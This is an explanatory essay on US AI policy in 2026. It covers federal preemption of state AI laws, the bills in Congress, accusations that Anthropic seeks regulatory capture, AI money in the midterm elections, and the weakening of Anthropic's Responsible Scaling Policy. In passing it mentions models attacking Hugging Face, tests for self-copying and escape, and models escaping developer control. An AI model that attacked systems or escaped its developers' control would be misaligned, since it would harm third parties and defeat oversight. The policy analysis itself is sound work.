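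Colorado was the first state to give way. Musk's company xAI sued the state over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In May the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts this as the task force's first win, and in practice it was. But Broadband Breakfast notes that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the suits, so the administration's legal theories remain largely untested.

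In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed another theory, that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC responded that the commission lacks the authority to preempt state law.

The administration had meanwhile asked Congress, in a four-page national framework dated 20 March 2026, to override three kinds of state law. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), these are laws that regulate AI development, that restrict the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or that penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep general laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, zoning powers over data centres, and control over their own use of AI. The administration also advised Congress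 not to create a new federal AI regulator. California's and New York's laws would probably not survive, since they regulate developers.

Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that Congress would find it extremely hard to pass anything like this, even under Republican control.

### The bills now in Congress

Later proposals offered more in exchange for barring state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported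 a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The same two members are behind the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could demand more.

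A federal floor can be hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. New York's law has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. If Congress adopted California's law as the national standard, a court could reasonably rule either way on whether New York's is more protective.

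In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz had defended much lighter rules in May 2025.

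| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would require of labs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| National framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other "undue burdens" | Mainly child safety measures | Recommendation to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Independent audits, among other duties | In the House; Trahan wants only a floor |
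| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope unpublished | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block models | No text published by mid-September |

Trump can veto anything the new Democratic Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for light rules that address the core concerns. But Democrats could prefer no federal law to a weak one, since a stalemate would leave the state laws in force.

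### The arguments for limited regulation

Many opponents of strict regulation accept some rules. The technology policy scholar Matthew Mittelsteadt told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that national transparency regulation is "absolutely the way to go". He prefers it to state regimes that impose audits, liability and even criminal penalties. His position is more defensible than the moratorium, and most of the arguments below support it better.

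The executive order objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and says that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. The strictest large state could then set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Bullock, who opposed the moratorium, agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

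So far, though, the rules for frontier labs hardly conflict, because New York largely copied California's. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states, but most of them do not concern frontier models. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. The complaint about conflicting rules has become stronger since then, because Illinois has added audits. If California also adopts its proposed safety standards and shutdown power, a lab could satisfy one state's rules and fail another's.

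According to the order, a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups, which cannot afford large legal departments. That is a fair objection to a law like Colorado's, which covered a wide range of businesses, but a poor one to SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to small companies.

Start-ups could still suffer indirectly, because many build their products on models from larger companies. This matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot supervise how others use downloaded copies, so if it is liable for that use, it may stop releasing the weights. Critics of SB 1047 feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would have this effect. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, and the national framework takes a similar position.

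Just Security replies that many harms come from design choices, and that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Open models strengthen both arguments. Developers have little control over an open model after release, which is a reason not to blame them for everything that follows. But nobody can withdraw the model either, so a safety rule could prevent the harm only before the model is published.

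**Competition with China.** According to the order, the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", and its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The most serious worry here is delay. If an American lab is a few months ahead of its Chinese rivals, an approval process of the same length could erase that lead. Mittelsteadt adds that American law would not bind bad actors abroad but could prevent people at home from using AI for defence. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that finds software flaws also helps people repair them.

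These points are much weaker objections to the existing state laws. Complying with these laws takes staff time but does not delay releases. Beating China also would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from an American lab's own tests. Amodei shares the goal of staying ahead of China, and in 2025 he praised the Trump administration for restricting exports of AI chips to China. The China argument is a much stronger objection to his later proposals, which would let the government block models or deliberately slow development.

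**Rules written too early.** A legislature that regulates a new technology may guess wrong about its dangers and then be slow to correct the mistake. Bullock accepts this as a legitimate reason to consider early preemption. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it asked for changes to SB 1047. SB 53 offers some evidence for it, because the legislators who defined a reportable incident in 2025 did not anticipate the kind of attack OpenAI's models carried out a year later.

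But California can amend that definition, and OpenAI has asked it to. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would also have been an early guess, and harder to correct. Bullock compares the ban to trying to settle who should regulate electricity a few years after its invention. Americans began using electric power at home in the 1880s, and cities were its main regulators until states began to take over in 1907. Congress did not take charge of wholesale sales across state lines until 1935, when it knew which parts of the industry crossed state borders. It left retail sales to the states.

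Defenders of the national framework can argue that it leaves victims with remedies because it preserves laws that apply to everyone. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and people can already sue a company that negligently injures them.

Just Security accuses AI companies of telling legislators that general laws are adequate, then telling courts that those laws do not fit AI. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service. They have also denied owing a duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. If judges reject these defences, existing law will cover more than the critics fear, but preventing a catastrophe would still be much better than suing after one.

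### Would preemption leave a gap?

Much depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. The March framework would impose obligations on developers mainly to protect children, and it would not require safety testing of frontier models before release. Just Security concludes that the states would have to give up their authority in exchange for a federal regime that does not regulate.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives an example from April 2026. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because of its hacking abilities, but no American regulator could have stopped the company if it had chosen otherwise. The state laws cannot halt a release either, but they do require companies to tell the public and the state about such risks. Preemption would have removed that duty, leaving the public even more dependent on the company's judgement.

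Congress has a respectable precedent for removing rules without replacing them. In 1978 it deregulated airlines and barred states from regulating their "rates, routes, or services" because it had concluded that competition would serve passengers better. But Bullock notes that airlines were an old industry by then and that states kept most of their other aviation laws, such as those on airport zoning. The moratorium would have blocked almost every state law on AI, which was much less well understood.

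The 2026 House and Senate proposals address much of this objection because both combine preemption with federal duties. Whether they address all of it depends on which state laws they would override. A federal law on catastrophic risk would be a good reason to replace SB 53, but not to cancel a state's rules on hiring software.

### Where the labs stand

Anthropic now asks for much more in exchange for preemption than Amodei did in 2025. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Quartz reported that the federal law would have to be at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. That proposal includes compulsory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models, so it is stricter than any state law in force. A federal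 copy of SB 53 would probably have satisfied Amodei in 2025, but it would not have met Anthropic's conditions by mid-2026.

Anthropic (2026) argues that even a strong federal law should preempt state rules only for functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. It says courts should resolve ambiguous wording in the states' favor, and that companies complying with the federal rules should not gain immunity from lawsuits under state law.

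Microsoft and Meta were on the other side in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for major technology companies, including those two. Both were thus willing to block state laws before Congress had written any rules, though they would not necessarily oppose every federal rule. xAI went beyond lobbying and sued Colorado.

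In March 2025, Google and OpenAI also asked the White House for federal action against a patchwork of state rules on frontier models. OpenAI suggested protecting companies from such rules if they worked with the federal government, which would have replaced binding state law with a voluntary arrangement.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic by supporting audits and mandatory national rules, but in June 2026 Altman still opposed any requirement for government approval before release. OpenAI could accept preemption in return for audits, whereas Anthropic's stated terms also include government power to block a model. The Senate negotiators' outline comes closer to those terms than any other proposal before Congress, although in September the negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have.

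## The charge that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors

David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, has said repeatedly since October 2025 that Anthropic asks for stricter rules than its rivals do because those rules would hurt competitors more than they would hurt Anthropic. Others have made the same accusation. Companies in many industries have used regulation this way, so the suspicion is reasonable to test.

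### Where the idea comes from

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A few companies share the gains and so have good reason to lobby, while the costs fall on millions of customers who barely notice them.

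An industry might ask the state to keep out new competitors or to restrict substitutes for its product. Stigler gave the example of butter producers, who would like the government to suppress margarine. For a lab that sells access to its models, the closest equivalent to margarine is an open model, which customers can download and run without paying the lab.

A rule can help a company even if compliance is expensive, as long as it hurts competitors more. So backing a rule that costs it money does not by itself prove that a company is sincere.

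Bruce Yandle, another economist, described a related pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same bans, which shut their legal competitors for a day. Anthropic is a harder case because the same person can play both parts. An employee may fear AI and also own shares that would rise in value if regulation held back a rival.

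### The accusation

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media reported that he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

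Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* reports that a week later Amodei also rejected the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

Sacks overstated Anthropic's role in the state laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's bills, and Anthropic's main effect on the first one, SB 1047, was to weaken it. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but that law largely exempts start-ups.

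Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific charge in November 2025, shortly after Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude. When Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said they were using dubious studies to scare people so that regulation would wipe out open models.

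LeCun's employer, Meta, had released open models, so it also had an interest in the matter. If Anthropic wanted to discredit open models, the campaign was an odd example to use, because the attackers had used a closed one. It does support one argument against open models, though, since Anthropic could cut off the attackers' access to Claude, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

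Sacks has changed his own version of the charge. In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", but allowed that its motives might be ideological rather than commercial, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This is a large concession, because a company that pushes for excessive regulation out of conviction is one of Yandle's Baptists, even if it is wrong.

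By July, Sacks was again accusing Anthropic of acting from commercial motives. Anthropic had complained to the US government that the Chinese company Alibaba was extracting Claude's abilities by systematically prompting it. Sacks argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, since American companies build on those models. He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)).

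Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, which proposed audits, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote Sacks as calling these measures "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He wrote that a company selling a single family of models could cope with the rules, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

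### Whom the rules would cover

Anthropic would probably favour rules that make entering the market expensive, exempt Anthropic or restrict open models if it wanted protection from competitors. If its support for regulation were sincere, it would accept rules that burden it, including some that burden it more than they burden its rivals.

None of the rules Anthropic has backed exempts Anthropic itself, and most exempt start-ups. In 2025 it proposed transparency requirements for companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, PPC Land reported. Its June 2026 framework raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, counting only revenue from AI and adjusting for inflation. A company could also meet the financial test by spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In either case, it must also have developed a model that took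 more than 10^25 computing operations to train. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so more models would count, but a company below both financial thresholds would still be exempt however much computation it used.

Simple arithmetic can test Sacks's argument about fixed costs. Suppose testing, reports, outside evaluators and extra security cost every covered company $10 million a year. That figure and all the revenues below, including Anthropic's, are assumptions chosen to keep the sums easy.

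| Company | Assumed yearly revenue | Covered by the June 2026 proposal? | Assumed yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | No | None | 0% |
| Company just above the threshold | $510 million | Yes, if it trains a large enough model | $10 million | 2% |
| Anthropic | $50 billion | Yes | $10 million | 0.02% |

Without a threshold, the start-up would pay 20% of its revenue, and Sacks would have a very good point. With the threshold, the company in the middle row pays the largest share of its revenue, a hundred times Anthropic's share. Anthropic would probably spend more than the minimum because it has more models to test, but even at ten times the cost, it would pay only 0.2% of its revenue.

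A company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue is a plausible future rival to Anthropic, so the accusation is more convincing for mid-sized challengers than for start-ups. Still, a cost of 2% of revenue is unlikely to keep such a company out of a market where new entrants may have to spend billions on computing. A long wait for an evaluator could do more damage.

The point about custom models is weaker. Under the June framework, a covered company would have to publish a general risk report at least every six months, but a new model would need a separate document only if it had materially greater dangerous abilities or materially weaker safeguards than the company's earlier models. A bank's customised version of an existing model would rarely meet either condition, and most banks would not be covered developers.

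Sacks has a better argument about the future. In October 2026, when a draft bill by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, he wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he predicted that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Computing does get cheaper, and Anthropic itself suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what a model can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If lawmakers also dropped the revenue condition, rules written for the largest companies could apply to small ones.

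A legislator could extend the rules to start-ups out of sincere concern for safety and still give Anthropic an advantage. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left smaller models out.

### Which companies the duties would hurt

SB 53 required little new work from Anthropic because, as the company acknowledged, the law formalised what many frontier labs already did. Such a law gives Anthropic some advantage over labs that have done less, since they have to catch up. But these are mostly other large companies, and a safety law is supposed to make careless companies catch up.

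The June framework includes more provisions that could hurt Anthropic. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. An agency might also be able to stop a lab from releasing further models, or restrict one already in use, if evaluators found a significant risk of catastrophe. A company with one of the most capable models is among the most likely to face such an order, and has a lot of revenue to lose. These provisions are the best evidence that Anthropic wants more than a barrier against competitors.

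The suspicion is strongest over open models. The framework does not ban them, but nobody can recall an open model once it is released. An agency willing to use its blocking power might therefore have to stop an open model before release, whereas it could let a closed one go ahead and restrict it later. The framework also asks for channels for labs to report distillation, the practice of training a new model on an existing one's answers. Anthropic can give security reasons for all of this, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It would also profit if customers had fewer cheap alternatives to Claude. Outsiders cannot tell from the proposal whether security or profit weighed more.

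Anthropic said the October draft represented the June framework, but the draft was much more lenient toward the labs. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

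The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking a dangerous model.

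The labs could also pay their own evaluators, and evaluators could certify themselves. In June Anthropic had warned that companies would shop for lenient evaluators, and had suggested licensing and rating evaluators and sometimes assigning them at random. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock expects that without such safeguards, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits available". The draft would also have overridden state frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and denied the Commerce Department any power to set standards for evaluators.

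Sacks describes a different kind of capture. He fears a heavy system of permissions that only the largest companies can afford, while Hashim and Calvin see a regulator too weak to stop such a company. Both complaints could apply to the same law. A law that required fixed paperwork from every covered company and had little chance of blocking a model would suit a large lab very well.

Hashim himself suggests another explanation, that the draft came from a company trying to protect itself from the government after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. That would still be self-interest, but the company would be guarding against an official who might abuse a blocking power. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than those in the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill.

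*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to block training as well as releases. Legislators who worry about capture can learn from the episode without giving up on regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that AI needs rules but that the government shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

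### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the industry also tried to influence who would write the rules, largely through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

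The larger network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which Rogelberg calls a super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the recipient as a nonprofit associated with the network and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction on Anthropic's gift may matter less than it seems, because money given for a group's other work can free up other donors'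 money for campaigns.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Public First spent almost twice as much to help Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
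| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |

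The last three results come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White gives a somewhat lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million. Sledge also gives a lower total for the Bores race, $21.3 million from the two networks together.

After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By then, public hostility to data centres and fear for jobs had made it awkward for candidates to accept AI money. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

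Stigler's theory fits best when an industry agrees on what it wants and the public isn't paying attention. In 2026 the AI industry was funding both sides of the debate over regulation, and voters were following it fairly closely. Leading the Future's donors also had interests of their own. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups, which gain from light rules, and Brockman helps run Anthropic's main rival.

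Public First's support for Bores is some evidence that Anthropic's allies wanted binding rules. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned dangerous releases, and a company that wanted only harmless paperwork would not want a rule that strict. But helping to elect friendly legislators also gives a company influence over the details of later bills, which can matter a great deal, as the October draft shows.

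### The public offering

Anthropic's commercial position grew much stronger during this argument. In February 2026 it was worth $380 billion, less than OpenAI. On 19 November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold for $83 and closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

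At its current size, Anthropic has more to gain from keeping competitors out than it did in 2023, when Amodei first asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests. It was then a small challenger, and costly tests could have hurt it more than Google or OpenAI. Anthropic may have been planning for the day it would lead the market, but a simpler explanation is that Amodei believed what he told the senators. His early testimony counts against the idea that the campaign began as a way to protect a dominant company.

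It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants now. Public shareholders have little voting power over the company, but its founders and staff who own shares still gain when the price rises. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned that month, wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sincere people could give way to such pressure gradually, for example in the wording of a bill, without deciding to deceive anyone.

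Critics also accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that slower AI development might benefit the world if the company's global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the deal (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026)). Doom marketing is a separate charge from regulatory capture, because a frightening claim can attract customers and investors even if no law passes.

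Anthropic's shares soared on 30 November, the day Amodei called for legal limits on AI development, according to Nitzberg (2026) in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. Investors may have thought that the limits would protect the company, or that Congress would never pass them. They may also have been reacting to Anthropic's disclosure the same day that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Although alarming for security, the disclosure was excellent publicity for Claude.

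## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the record of voluntary restraint

How much regulation frontier labs need depends partly on how well they restrain themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test because it was the first safety framework of its kind and, for more than two years, included a promise to stop if safety work fell behind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a lab that stops alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead.

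### How the original policy worked

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy dealt only with catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the AI model.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on US government rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A program that could only play chess belonged at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model could sometimes supply information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running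 without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level required its own safeguards. Some protected the model against theft or escape and had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Others governed the model's use, including by Anthropic's own staff. For ASL-3, the company had to make its model weights hard for criminals or terrorists to steal and expensive for a state to steal. Before release, world-class experts also had to test the model for dozens of hours on each subject without getting dangerous help from it.

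Because a model can become dangerous in the middle of training, Anthropic said it would test for the next level at least every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure counts better training methods as extra computation. The company also aimed to design its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. If a test at 90 units found nothing, the next would come by 360 and give the warning well before the model reached 600.

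If the safeguards for the next level were ready at that point, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the protections against theft and escape were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

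The commitment was always qualified. Anthropic's board could change the policy, provided the company published the change first. The company also reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened this exception considerably. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. But this was in a footnote, and seven months later the opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

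The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that screen questions and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop the safeguards. But the company also says they came at a reasonable cost, so the episode did not test whether it would stop training when stopping was expensive.

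### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of its old commitments into the second group.

| Subject | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release, with an exception if a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals can show that their own risks are contained |
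| Protecting the weights of future models from states | Company commitment | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do much of the work of AI research | Show that the risks are acceptable | Security projects, closer monitoring inside the company, alignment tests and a published report |
| Overall danger of its models | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But its two new promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if Anthropic has a close rival that is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit it to pausing.

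The most useful addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must judge how dangerous its models are overall and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The reports must cover any internal model that poses significant extra risk. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it must say so and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result, so the public has to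 rely on the company's own account of how well it did.

The company gave several reasons for the change, including that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but that was unlikely if the company itself was unsure whether it had crossed one.

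A single company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards the old policy seemed to require. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

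Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a good reason to change the policy, but an even better reason to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to support it on balance. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. But they think governments would have noticed if a leading lab had stopped work because its own model was too dangerous, and that a report in which the lab calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will cause much less alarm. They also worry that other labs will use the revision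 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. The company followed its own procedure for amending the policy, but people who relied on the promise had reason to feel misled. Williams and Freund say Anthropic let them think the promise was binding and failed to correct them.

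California's SB 53 would probably not have prevented this. Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Even if the law had applied to the policy, Anthropic could still have weakened it, because SB 53 lets companies weaken their own frameworks.

### Why a lab might not stop alone

Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead.

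Suppose two labs, A and B, can each either pause to finish their safeguards or continue. The invented scores in this table show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting both its business and its share of the danger.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A continues | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A should continue whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore continue and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused. Promising to pause does not solve the problem, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise.

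Now suppose that a law takes 2 points from any lab that continues.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A continues | A 2, B 0 | A −1, B −1 |

Pausing is now the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both labs pause and score 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Both are better off than they were without the law, which is why a company might sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it.

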